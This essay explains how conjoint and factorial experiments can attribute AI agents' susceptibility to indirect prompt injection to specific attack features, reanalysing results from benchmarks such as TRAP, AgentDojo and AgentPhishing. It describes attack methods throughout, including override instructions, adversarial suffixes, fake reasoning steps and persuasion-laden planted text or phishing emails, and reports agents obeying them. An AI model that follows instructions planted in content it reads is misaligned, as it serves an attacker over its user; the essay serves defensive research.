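# Attributing AI agent vulnerability to specific attack features with conjoint and factorial designs

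## Why an attack success rate does not show which feature caused the failure

Factorial and conjoint experiments vary several features at once and independently, so researchers can tell how much each one changes the outcome. Agronomists developed such designs for field trials, and marketers adapted them to consumer products. Security researchers can use them to study attacks on AI agents. In these experiments, the outcome is whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the features are things like the tone of the attacker's text or the page where the agent found it.

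An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email client or a web browser. The user states a task, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a search of the inbox. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the longer input and picks its next call, and this loop repeats until the model writes an answer to the user. Everything reaches the model as text, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

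In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits that weakness by planting instructions in content that the agent will read while doing a task for its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. In a typical case from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. If the agent books it, the attack has worked. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists web pages, tool outputs, tool descriptions and memory records as separate paths by which outside text reaches an agent.

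### What the success rate measures

The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Two benchmarks from 2024 did much to establish it for agents. Zhan and colleagues paired each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, which gave 1,054 test cases. An agent built on GPT-4 carried out the attacker's instruction in 24% of them. Debenedetti and colleagues built mock office, Slack, travel and banking environments and paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 629 cases. After each run, a program checks the state of the environment, for instance whether money has moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still used the second benchmark.

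The ASR ranks models reasonably well when they face the same attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose their own targets and some were far more skilled than others, but that alone probably doesn't explain a seventeenfold gap.

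An attack success rate is much less useful for diagnosing a failure, because it averages over cases that differ in almost every respect. One attacker goal in AgentDojo's travel environment succeeded in 0% of runs, even though the agent often did one of its two unrelated parts (book an expensive hotel, then email the user's personal data). The 0% reflects the difficulty of completing both parts rather than the agent refusing the attack.

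### Attributes, levels and profiles

To study which feature caused a failure, a researcher has to break the attack into parts. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) builds its injections from five interchangeable components, including a persuasion principle, a location on the page and how closely the text fits the user's task.

In the vocabulary of conjoint analysis, each feature that the experimenter varies is an attribute, and each value it can take is a level. Suppose a team tests an agent on a mock library website. The planted text asks the agent to put a green star next to a certain novel, which harms nobody and is easy to check. The team varies three attributes:

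| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Persuasion style | plain request; authority (the text invokes the head librarian); urgency (the text mentions a deadline) |
| Location | a reader's review; a notice on the front page |
| Task context | the user wants a novel recommended; the user wants a reading list tidied |

An attack profile is one complete combination, such as authority, front-page notice and reading list, and there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 profiles. The team builds the site so that either task takes the agent through both pages, which ensures that it sees the attack text on whichever page it appears.

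Suppose the ASR over all runs is 25%. An agent that yields easily to authority could produce this rate, and so could one that trusts whatever appears on the front page. Researchers usually take one of three shortcuts to identify the cause, and each can give the wrong answer.

### Comparing whole attacks

The most common shortcut is to run several complete attacks and compare their success rates. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four injection messages on GPT-4o: an order to disregard earlier instructions, the message from InjecAgent, a bare to-do note, and their own "important message". Their own message clearly succeeded most often, but it differed from the to-do note in several ways at once. It described the extra task as important, addressed the model by name and gave the victim's real name as the sender. Any one of these features could have raised the success rate by itself, or they might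 have worked only in combination. The comparison is enough for someone who just needs a strong attack to test a defence with, but it gives little guidance on what to defend against.

Comparisons between settings have the same problem. Attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this may be because attackers there control a large part of what the tools return. That is plausible, but the Slack environment also has its own tools, user tasks and set of five attacker goals, and the comparison cannot rule out any of these as the cause.

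Survey experiments can have the same problem. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) discusses one in which researchers changed the face, name and country of origin of an immigrant in a news story. Readers may infer education, language and religion from those cues, so the experiment cannot show which of these attributes affected their opinions. When features always vary together in the data, their effects cannot be separated, which statisticians call aliasing.

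### Changing one feature at a time

Changing a single feature of a fixed baseline attack isolates that feature's effect, but only at that baseline. If the library team tests authority only in reviews, and only when the user wants a list tidied, it learns nothing about the effect of authority on the front page.

How much this matters depends on whether features interact, meaning that the effect of one changes with the level of another. Debenedetti and colleagues published a small test of two changes to a message, made separately and together. The attack success rate on GPT-4o was 45.8% with no names in the message, 46.1% with the user's correct name, and 44.8% with the model's correct name. Adding the two effects gives a prediction of 45.1% for both names together, but the measured rate was 47.7%.

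That gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence. If each rate comes from 629 independent runs, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points, so chance could easily produce it. The standard error may be smaller because the same cases recur in all four conditions, but the published totals are not detailed enough to calculate it. Checking whether the effects add up still requires running the combination.

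The discrepancy between models was much larger. Zhan and colleagues repeated their whole benchmark with one fixed prefix before every attacker instruction, a familiar type that tells the model to disregard what came before. The ASR rose from 23.6% to 47.0% on the GPT-4 agent but fell from 11.4% to 3.4% on Claude-2. They hypothesize that the prefix makes an agent both more likely to obey and more likely to notice that something is wrong, and that the second effect was stronger in Claude-2. Both models are long obsolete, and the figures can't be applied to current ones. But a team that had tested the prefix on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that it strengthens attacks, when it weakened them on Claude-2.

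### Labelling attacks afterwards

The easiest shortcut is to label existing attacks by their features and check which labels go with success, which requires no new runs. The library example, with invented numbers, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose persuasion style has no effect, and attacks succeed 40% of the time in reviews and 10% of the time on the front page. Suppose also that the attack writers put 80 of 100 authority texts on the front page and 80 of 100 plain requests in reviews, with the rest of each in the other location. Authority texts then succeed 16% of the time and plain requests 34%. Authority appears to lower the success rate by 18 points, but the whole difference is due to location.

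Real collections have this structure because attackers deliberately combine features. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the competition's attacks into 27 strategies. Fabricated reasoning steps had the highest ASR (4.3%), followed by requests to suppress critical thinking (4.1%) and promises or threats (4.0%). But an average attempt used about four strategies, so one success counts towards the ASR of all four. Some participants also submitted many attempts built on a single strategy, so a strategy's ASR partly reflects which participants favoured it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks against all the models, three other strategies ranked above fabricated reasoning.

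*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, October 2026) is the clearest recent case, partly because its claims are careful. The benchmark tests agents against a close relative of prompt injection: emails that use social engineering, rather than fake system messages or explicit overrides, to get them to reveal secrets. A language model wrote the emails, following instructions that an optimiser had tuned against six target agents. Another model then scored the emails for psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, liking, and scarcity or urgency.

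In 51 of the 180 evaluations analyzed, the agent failed to treat the email as suspect, and in 21 it complied with the request. Tan and colleagues report φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that runs from −1 to 1. Detection failure correlated negatively with authority (φ = −0.15) and urgency (φ = −0.20), but positively with commitment (φ = +0.24), which typically meant posing the request as the next step in work already under way. Urgency also correlated negatively with compliance (φ = −0.15).

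These correlations are weak evidence that agents have learned to distrust bosses and deadlines, though they may have. A correlation of −0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the outcome, and even if all 180 evaluations were independent, it would be only two standard errors from zero. The features also tended to occur together. Several of the tuned instructions that called for a work-in-progress story also called for a calm tone and a less prominent request, so an email without urgency tended to have other advantages. The correlations also combine results from different agents. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every phishing email in the paper's cross-agent comparison. If the emails written for Sonnet mentioned deadlines more often, urgency would correlate negatively with attack success simply because those emails targeted a more resistant agent.

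Tan and colleagues write that their correlations are "not evidence that individual principles independently cause the observed outcomes". They also deliberately changed the framing for two agents. Removing the commitment framing raised GPT-5.4's detection rate from 25% to 58% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 67% to 92%. Replacing it with authority plus urgency raised both to 100%. This experiment is better evidence than the correlations, but it is small (the rates are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests a dozen phishing emails per condition). It also cannot separate the effects of authority and urgency, because they were added together.

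### Assigning features independently

The remedy is to assign each feature at random, independently of the others, instead of letting the attacker or the optimiser choose. In the library example, the team flips a coin to decide each text's location, whatever its persuasion style. About half of the authority texts then appear in reviews and half on the front page, as do the plain requests. Both styles succeed about 25% of the time, and the spurious 18-point gap disappears. Some imbalance remains by chance, but it shrinks as the number of runs grows. Because the runs include combinations of style and location, the team can also check whether authority works differently on the front page than in reviews.

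As survey researchers also know, random assignment separates the effects of the assigned attributes from one another and from those of the task and the model, but it does not separate features bundled within a single level. If every authority text is also longer than every plain request, the team cannot tell the effect of authority from the effect of length. It therefore needs several differently constructed texts for each level.

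A full factorial experiment runs every combination, which is easy with 12 profiles but soon becomes impractical with more. A conjoint experiment instead draws each profile's levels at random. *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with ten attributes of imaginary presidential candidates, whose levels combine into 362,880 possible candidates. The 503 respondents judged 30 candidates each, so they saw at most about 4% of the possibilities, which was enough to estimate the average effect of each attribute.

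In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Fisher, then a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, argued for trials that vary several factors together and called the maxim that one should ask nature a single question at a time "wholly mistaken". The word "conjoint" came later, from mathematical psychology, where Luce and Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement in 1964. Green and Rao took it into marketing in 1971, and it caught on there because asking customers about hypothetical cars or hotels was far cheaper than building prototypes. For decades the analysis relied on assumptions about how people weigh one feature against another. Hainmueller and colleagues dropped those assumptions in 2014. They defined the effect of an attribute as a comparison between outcomes under different assigned levels, averaged over the other attributes, and showed that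 random assignment is enough to estimate it, whether respondents maximise utility or follow a rule of thumb. This suits AI agents well because nobody has a trustworthy model of how an agent decides whether to obey a planted instruction.

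## Choosing the effect to estimate

Authority might strengthen an attack in a reader's review but weaken it on the front page, and it might work only on some models. A single figure for "the effect of authority" averages over these differences in a way the researcher chooses. Statisticians call the chosen quantity the estimand. Researchers should fix it before the first run, because the same data can give quite different effects depending on what the estimand averages over and what it compares authority with.

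### Potential outcomes for an agent run

Hainmueller and colleagues define effects in terms of potential outcomes. A subject has one potential outcome for each treatment it could receive, but the researcher sees only the outcome of the treatment it did receive. Y(a) is the outcome of an agent's run with attack profile a. It is 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 if it doesn't. In the library example, the effect of authority on one run is Y(authority, front page, tidying) minus Y(plain request, front page, tidying).

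A survey researcher can't observe both terms for the same person in the same state, because the person has already seen one version by the time they judge the other. With an agent, the researcher can avoid this by wiping its history before running it on the other version, but even identical runs can end differently. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* describes two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same calendar page with the same planted text. In one run the agent followed the page's instruction to click the attacker's link, and in the other it dismissed the link as a distraction.

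A success probability therefore describes each profile better than a fixed outcome does. For profile a, this probability is p(a), averaged over the agents under study. Repeated runs can estimate p(a) for a single profile, but people usually want to know the effect of authority in general rather than in one exact combination of features.

### The marginal mean and the AMCE

Split a profile into the level of the attribute of interest, s, and the combination of levels of all the other attributes, b. Give each combination b a weight w(b), with the weights adding up to 1. The marginal mean of level s is then

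M(s) = Σ w(b) × p(s, b)

where Σ means adding up over all combinations b. It is the average success rate of attacks that have level s. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of s, compared with a reference level r, is

AMCE(s, r) = Σ w(b) × [p(s, b) − p(r, b)] = M(s) − M(r)

The AMCE is the change in the success probability when only the attribute of interest changes from r to s, averaged over all the settings. The right-hand side shows that it is also the difference between two marginal means, which is how *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) presents it.

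Here are invented success probabilities for the library site:

| Location and task | Plain request | Authority | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, recommending a novel | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Review, tidying a list | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Front page, recommending a novel | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Front page, tidying a list | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Equal weights | 25% | 30% | +5 points |

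With equal weights, the marginal means are 25% and 30%, so the AMCE of authority is 5 points. With 80% of the weight on reviews, the AMCE rises to 11 points, and with all the weight on the front page, it is −5 points, although the agent is the same in each case. The AMCE depends on the weights whenever the attribute interacts with others, so readers cannot interpret it unless the report states the weights.

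Hainmueller and colleagues see this dependence as a strength because the AMCE makes it explicit. An ordinary experiment's results also hold only for its particular setting, but researchers often forget to say so. They also see a danger, since a researcher could pick weights that exaggerate an effect. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest weighting all combinations equally unless there is a strong reason not to, such as matching how often real attackers use each one. The weights need not match the frequencies in the experiment, but they can cover only combinations that the experiment included.

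The size of an effect also depends on the reference level. Suppose the marginal mean of urgency on the library site is 20%. Authority then has an AMCE of 5 points against a plain request and 10 points against urgency. A plain request is the natural reference here because the effects then measure what persuasion adds. The marginal means don't depend on the reference level, so publishing them alongside the effects is useful. They also show whether a 5-point effect raised the success rate from 1% to 6% or from 60% to 65%, which call for different reactions.

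When the experimenter draws each attribute independently, the team can estimate the AMCE by subtracting the success rate of all runs with level r from the success rate of all runs with level s. The team can ignore the other attributes in this calculation because randomisation balances them. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, stress that this works even when attributes interact.

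### The identifying assumptions

A difference between two success rates is a causal effect only under certain conditions. Hainmueller and colleagues state three for people answering surveys, and some of these are easier to meet with a language model.

The **no carryover** condition requires that a respondent's answer to one profile not depend on the profiles they judged before or will judge later, or on how far along they are in the survey. People remember earlier questions and get tired. A model does neither if every run starts with an empty history, so meeting the condition is mostly a matter of resetting everything between runs. An agent with persistent memory can violate it, as can a test site that keeps changes from earlier runs. One calendar task in TRAP is to report the details of an event and then delete it. If the attack text is in that event and nobody restores the calendar, the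 next run will contain no attack but will be logged as one the agent resisted.

The assumption also requires that responses stay stable over time. It fails if a company updates the model during the experiment without changing its name. Randomizing the run order still keeps the comparison between levels fair, because both levels then have runs before and after the update, but the estimate becomes an average over the two versions.

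Survey researchers check for carryover by estimating the same effect separately for each round of questions. In an experiment on attitudes to immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues found that needing an interpreter, rather than speaking fluent English, lowered an applicant's chance of being chosen by 13 to 19 percentage points in each of five rounds. The pooled estimate was 16 points, and the differences between rounds were not statistically significant. An agent team can compare early runs with late ones in the same way.

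The **no-order-effect** condition requires that swapping two profiles shown side by side does not change which one a respondent chooses. With one planted text per run, the condition holds trivially because there is nothing to swap. It is no longer trivial if a page contains two competing attack texts.

The order of attributes within a profile is a harder problem. Voter studies usually show attributes as rows in a table, which researchers can shuffle. Planted text is normally prose, and reordering prose can make it incoherent, as Bansak and colleagues point out. If the appeal to authority always opens the text, the study can estimate its effect only in that position.

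The **randomised attributes** assumption requires that the assigned levels be unrelated to how the agent would react, and that every combination that enters the average have some chance of appearing. Choosing the levels with a random number generator satisfies the first condition, but researchers can undo the randomisation by discarding runs afterwards. For example, if urgent texts often send the agent into a loop and the team deletes runs that time out, the remaining urgent runs are no longer comparable with the remaining plain ones.

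When some combinations of attributes are impossible, an average effect can't always cover every profile. In the immigration experiment, doctors always had at least some college education, so the effect of having no schooling is undefined for doctors and the average has to leave them out.

### Why agent studies score one profile at a time

In the typical voter study, respondents see two candidates and must choose one. Bansak and colleagues call this paired design the most popular among political scientists. A forced choice resembles a ballot and may push people to think harder about trade-offs. In one comparison with real votes on citizenship in Switzerland, paired designs tended to match those votes more closely than single-profile designs did.

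An agent under attack encounters a planted text while doing something else, and it either complies or doesn't. It may resist every attack or fall for every one, and that difference matters most. A forced choice between two attack profiles would hide it, because one of the two wins by construction and the average success rate is 50% for any agent. Scoring each profile on its own preserves the absolute success rate, so the marginal means have a direct security meaning that those from a forced choice lack.

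Using a single profile also simplifies the estimand. In a paired design, a candidate's chance of winning depends on its opponent, so the AMCE averages over the opponent's attributes as well as the candidate's own. With a single profile there is no opponent, which leaves the formula above.

Researchers learn little from single profiles about agents that resist or comply with almost every attack. If a model resists every attack, all its average marginal component effects (AMCEs) are zero. Persuasion style could still matter for that model, since stronger attacks might succeed in one style and fail in another.

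### A worked example: TRAP

TRAP, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, makes a good worked example because it varied two features of the text in every combination. The agents worked on clones of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. Each site had three user tasks, 18 in total, such as finding a new deadline in an email or collecting complaints about a pizzeria. The agents read each page as a structured text listing of its elements, without a screenshot, and could take at most 35 steps.

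The planted text sat in a field that an outsider could plausibly edit, such as a review or the address of an event. It urged the agent to click a button or link leading to an attacker's website, and the click counted as a successful attack. This outcome is narrower than the multi-step goals in AgentDojo, but an agent can't appear to resist the attack just because it lacks the skill to finish it. It doesn't measure what the agent would do on the attacker's site.

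Each text combined one of seven persuasion principles with one of five manipulation methods, which are techniques aimed at language models in particular:

- adversarial suffixes (odd strings of characters at the end of the text)
- chain-of-thought injection (fake reasoning steps for the model to adopt)
- many-shot conditioning (made-up examples of compliance)
- role-play
- override instructions (orders to disregard earlier instructions)

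The 35 pairings and 18 tasks gave 630 combinations. Each of six models ran every combination once, for 3,780 runs, and 948 attacks succeeded (25%). The success rate was 13% for GPT-5, 17% for LLaMA 4 Maverick, 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 27% for GPT-OSS-120B, 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. These models date from February to August 2025, so the rates describe the agents of that year. LLaMA's 17% probably overstates its resistance to attack, because it completed only 22% of the user tasks with no attack present, against 89% for GPT-5, and an agent that can't carry out its task may never reach the planted text.

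The paper gives the number of successes for each principle and method. Because the design is a full crossing, the number of attempts is easy to work out. Each principle appeared with 5 methods, 18 tasks and 6 models, which makes 540 runs. Each method appeared with 7 principles, 18 tasks and 6 models, which makes 756. The last two columns of this table are calculations from the published counts:

| Level | Successes | Share of all 948 successes | Success rate | Difference from lowest level |
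|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion principle (540 runs each)** | | | | |
| Social proof | 172 | 18.1% | 31.9% | +13.5 points |
| Consistency | 170 | 17.9% | 31.5% | +13.1 |
| Reciprocity | 134 | 14.1% | 24.8% | +6.5 |
| Scarcity | 130 | 13.7% | 24.1% | +5.7 |
| Authority | 130 | 13.7% | 24.1% | +5.7 |
| Liking | 113 | 11.9% | 20.9% | +2.6 |
| Unity | 99 | 10.4% | 18.3% | reference |
| **Manipulation method (756 runs each)** | | | | |
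| Adversarial suffixes | 232 | 24.5% | 30.7% | +16.1 points |
| Chain-of-thought injection | 226 | 23.8% | 29.9% | +15.3 |
| Many-shot conditioning | 226 | 23.8% | 29.9% | +15.3 |
| Role-play | 154 | 16.2% | 20.4% | +5.8 |
| Override instructions | 110 | 11.6% | 14.6% | reference |

The success rates are marginal means, and the differences between them are estimated average marginal component effects (AMCEs). Switching from unity (an appeal to shared identity) to social proof (a claim that others have already complied) raised the success rate by 13.5 points, averaged with equal weights over five methods, 18 tasks and six models. Switching from override instructions to an adversarial suffix raised it by 16.1 points.

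TRAP fully crossed the levels instead of drawing them at random, which serves the same purpose. Each principle appeared equally often with the same tasks, methods and models, so none of those can explain the gap between principles. This assumes that buttons and links, which alternated, were spread evenly across the principles.

The 13.5-point difference between social proof and unity is easy to overinterpret. None of the seven principles is a plain request, so the experiment can compare kinds of persuasion but can't measure how much persuasion adds to an attack. Unity also has the lowest rate, so using it as the reference makes every other principle look effective. With authority as the reference, social proof is 7.8 points higher and unity is 5.7 points lower. Comparing the highest and lowest of seven rates after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the difference, because chance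 partly determines which principles rank first and last.

### Why shares of successes mislead

The paper itself reports the shares in the third column and correctly labels them as proportions of the successful attacks, but they are easy to mistake for success rates. Social proof was used in 18.1% of the successful attacks, while its success rate, the share of attacks using social proof that worked, was 31.9%.

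The difference between two shares isn't an effect either. Social proof and unity are 7.7 points apart in their shares of the successes but 13.5 points apart in their success rates. Shares rank the levels within one attribute correctly, because each of those levels had the same number of runs, but they can misrank levels of different attributes. Role-play, a method, has a larger share than reciprocity, a principle (16.2% against 14.1%), but a lower success rate (20.4% against 24.8%). The successes are divided among five methods but seven principles, so the average share is larger for a method.

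Ranking levels by their number of successes can also fail within an attribute when the levels have unequal numbers of attempts. If the experimenters had run unity twice as often, with the same 18.3% success rate, it would have had 198 successes to social proof's 172 and topped the list, even though it was still the least effective of the seven principles.

The pilot study in *EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. It showed deceptive pop-ups using five kinds of language to three agents that operate graphical interfaces, then sorted the successful pop-ups into groups. Trust, which combined authority and general persuasion, accounted for 56.6% of the successes, urgency for 40.0%, and social proof and threats together for the remaining 3.4%. Because trust and urgency made up 96.6% of the successes, *EVA* concluded that they were the two productive directions and built its attack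 generator around them.

But Lu and colleagues don't report how often they tried each kind, so the shares are compatible with very different conclusions. If they tried all five equally often, trust had 40% of the attempts, urgency 20%, and social proof and threats together 40%. Urgency would then have the highest success rate, about 1.4 times that of trust, even though trust has the larger share of successes. Social proof and threats would be weak, with less than a tenth of trust's success rate. If instead 96.6% of the attempts used trust or urgency, in the same proportions as the successes, then trust, urgency, and the other two kinds combined would all have the same success rate.

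The second possibility is plausible, because a person or language model asked to write a deceptive pop-up may well start with a security warning or a countdown. The pilot's result may therefore reflect what pop-up writers tend to write rather than what works on agents. Publishing the number of attempts per category would settle the question, and TRAP's low-to-middling results for authority are a reason not to assume an answer without those numbers.

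### What an average over models can hide

Political scientists have argued that even a correctly calculated AMCE can mislead. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) object to reading it as the preference of a majority. It combines how many respondents react to an attribute with how strongly they react, so a few people with intense views can outweigh many with mild ones, and the AMCE can point in the opposite direction from what most respondents prefer.

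Suppose three voters choose between candidates who differ in three yes-or-no attributes, one of which is army service. The first voter always prefers a veteran. The other two prefer non-veterans, but only when the candidates are tied on the other two attributes. Against a randomly drawn opponent, army service raises a candidate's chance with the first voter from 25% to 75% and lowers it with each of the others by 12.5 points. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the average of +50, −12.5 and −12.5, or about +8 points, even though two of the three voters prefer non-veterans.

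*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, by Bansak and colleagues (2023), accepts the arithmetic but defends using the average. Under the chosen distribution of candidates and voters, the AMCE is the attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, and a review of 82 articles found that vote shares were by far the most common quantity of interest in election research. Like any average treatment effect, the AMCE combines how many people have a preference with how strong that preference is. Counting only how many voters prefer an attribute also has defects, because most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate, all else being equal, without handedness ever deciding an election.

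I think both sides are right about their own question, and the dispute is mostly about which question a study is answering.

 For elections, the vote share is a sensible answer because a ballot really does add voters together.

In an agent study, AI models take the place of the voters, but nothing adds up their responses the way an election adds up votes, and a pooled effect can come from just one or two models. In TRAP, social proof had 73 more successes than unity, and each of the six models had 90 runs per principle. If the extra successes were spread evenly, the effect would be about 13.5 points in each model. If they all came from two models, the effect would average about 41 points in those two and zero in the other four. The pooled AMCE is the same in both cases, but in the second, a company using one of the other four models would have no reason to worry about social proof in particular.

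The published counts by principle combine all six models, so we can't tell from them which case is closer to the truth. The paper's descriptions of individual models suggest that the principles' effects differ considerably between models. Social proof has the highest pooled success rate, but the paper names it as a leading weakness only for GPT-5, where it ties with consistency. Authority's pooled rate is 24.1%, slightly below the overall rate of 25.1%. But it was the most successful principle against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so it must have done worse than average against the other four models combined.

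Other work also gives reason to expect such differences. Hung and colleagues had five language models answer the questions from six published conjoint studies in place of the human respondents, and the estimated effects varied between models. This evidence is indirect because the models were expressing preferences on topics such as immigration and housing, not resisting attacks.

*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* concludes that a conjoint study of the usual size can't recover the fraction of voters who prefer an attribute, because each person answers too few questions. Agent researchers can query each model as many times as their budget allows, so they can estimate a separate AMCE for each one. Publishing these alongside the pooled AMCE shows directly how many models react to an attack feature and how strongly.

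The pooled figure is still useful to someone who faces a mixture of models, such as a website owner who wants to know which planted texts are most dangerous to visiting agents. The owner should weight each model by its share of the site's traffic. The table above weights all six models equally, which is unlikely to match the traffic of any real website.

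## Turning persuasion style, location and task context into testable levels

Random assignment can't separate authority from other features that always come with it, such as a formal tone or a mention of rules. Separating them depends on how the team defines the levels and writes the texts.

In psychology, construct validity is how well a manipulation captures the concept it is named after. The name alone is a poor guide to what a study tested. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* illustrates authority with an administrator's notice that a step is legally required. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), who studied whether persuasion on one topic changes how an agent handles a later, unrelated task, define authority as an appeal to credible standards or expert practice. An agent could easily obey the notice and ignore the appeal, so pooling the two results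 for "authority" would average the effects of different manipulations.

### What a level has to hold fixed

Moving from one level to another should leave five things alone: the attacker's goal, the requested action, and the text's length, format and position.

The goal and the action are the easiest to control. The team writes the request once and pastes it unchanged into every text, so that only the sentences around it contain the persuasion. If the request were for a green star in the authority texts and an email in the urgency texts, the comparison would partly measure how readily the agent sends emails.

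The format of a planted text can affect its success more than the persuasion principle it uses. On its Gmail clone, TRAP compared 35 pairs of planted texts under the same user task, where one version used a button and the other a hyperlink. The button versions succeeded 46% of the time against 6% on both GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 66% against 9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These gaps are roughly three to four times the 13.5-point gap between the benchmark's best and worst persuasion principles. A team whose authority texts happened to contain more buttons would wrongly attribute the buttons' large effect to authority.

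Text length needs to be checked for each level, because a fairly small overall spread can hide differences between levels. The planted texts in TRAP averaged 787 characters with a standard deviation of 98. The standard deviation would be about the same if half the principles had texts of about 690 characters and the other half about 880.

Position includes where the text sits within its field and how many copies appear. In one logged run on TRAP's food-delivery site, the same planted text filled four review slots. An agent that reads an instruction four times may respond differently from one that reads it once, so a fair comparison of two locations needs the same number of copies in each.

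### Why persuasion style is the hardest attribute

A researcher can move a text from a review to the front page without changing its wording, but adding authority to the text means changing the words. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), call a feature like authority a latent treatment, meaning that the experimenter can manipulate it only by changing the text that contains it.

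They describe each text by two quantities. Z is the feature of interest, which the researcher codes as present (1) or absent (0) using a written rule. B stands for everything else in the text that affects readers, and the researcher doesn't know what it includes. The average effect of the feature is then

Σ Pr(b) × [E(Y | Z = 1, B = b) − E(Y | Z = 0, B = b)]

where E is the average response of readers and the sum runs over every combination b of the other features. It has the same form as the average marginal component effect (AMCE), except that b now covers features that nobody assigned or recorded.

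Comparing the average response to texts with and without the feature gives the right answer if either of two conditions holds. The other features may be unrelated to Z across the set of texts, or they may have no effect on readers. Fong and Grimmer show what happens when both fail, using invented figures for political advertisements. Some of the ads attack an opponent, and the ads also come in two kinds that differ in whether they focus on policy:

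| | Turnout after a non-negative ad | Turnout after a negative ad | Share of non-negative ads | Share of negative ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 40% | 35% | one third | three quarters |
| Second kind | 50% | 39% | two thirds | one quarter |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points in the first kind of ad and 11 in the second. Each kind makes up half of the ads, so the true average effect is −8 points. But the negative ads are mostly of the first kind, which has lower turnout anyway. Average turnout is 36.0% after negative ads and 46.7% after the others, so the simple comparison gives −10.7 points. This estimate is wrong even though every viewer saw a randomly chosen ad, because random assignment makes the viewers comparable, but the negative ads still differ from the others in kind.

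The problem is common even in leading political science journals. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two of them that used text as a treatment. Their percentages imply that in about 29 articles another feature could have changed along with the one of interest, and that about 47 used a single text per condition. The five conjoint experiments all avoided the first fault but used a single text per condition. Planted text is usually prose, so an agent experiment risks both faults.

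Not every accompanying feature is a confounder. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that are consequences of the treatment, such as the harsh tone of a negative ad, which they count as part of what makes the ad negative. A team testing authority also has to decide which features belong to it. The claim that somebody in charge wants the action done clearly does. A formal tone often comes with authority, but the team can separate the two, since a head librarian can write a casual note. A deadline is a different persuasion style. The team should record these decisions in a short codebook before anyone writes a text, because afterwards it is tempting to define authority as whatever the successful texts had in common.

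### Several wordings for each level

Even if an authority text and a plain request differ only in authority, the result of comparing them applies only to that pair. Authority might work in a short, polite message and fail in a long, blunt one, and a single pair can't show this. Fong and Grimmer call the result from a single pair a local effect. Extending it to authority in general requires assuming that the effect doesn't depend on the rest of the text.

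Psychologists met the same difficulty in experiments on words and sentences. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticised what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers tested many people on a few words, accounted statistically only for the variation among people, and then drew conclusions about the whole language, as if other words would have given the same result. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) and found that, in extreme cases, tests that didn't account for variation among both people and words gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

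Agent studies are prone to this mistake because repeating a run is much easier than writing another text. The 540 runs behind TRAP's figure for social proof used only five templates, one for each manipulation method. The sample text for social proof also claims that other users finished the task this way, which gives an agent a practical reason to click even if it has no tendency to follow a crowd. More runs with the same templates can't separate the effect of that practical reason from the effect of following a crowd.

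A small check by Jeong and colleagues suggests how much wording can matter. GPT-4.1-nano generated the persuasive sentences in their main experiments, and they repeated one tactic, evidence-based argument, with sentences from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had changed its stated opinion, its later web research took an average of 114 seconds with the GPT-4.1-nano sentences and 67 seconds with the Gemini ones. The gap between agents that changed their opinion and agents that didn't was only 11 seconds with one model and 14 with the other. The gap was in the same direction for both, which is reassuring, but the choice of model apparently affected research time more than whether the agent changed its opinion.

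The remedy is to write several texts per level, preferably in matched sets. The team first writes base texts that vary in tone, vocabulary and structure. It then makes one version of each base text for every style, changing only the sentences that carry the persuasion. For example, a chatty base text and a stiff one each get an authority version, an urgency version and a plain version. This design makes chattiness unrelated to style, which meets the first of the two conditions above. Varying the base texts also makes the average less dependent on any one of them. Using more than one writer, human or machine, helps for the same reason.

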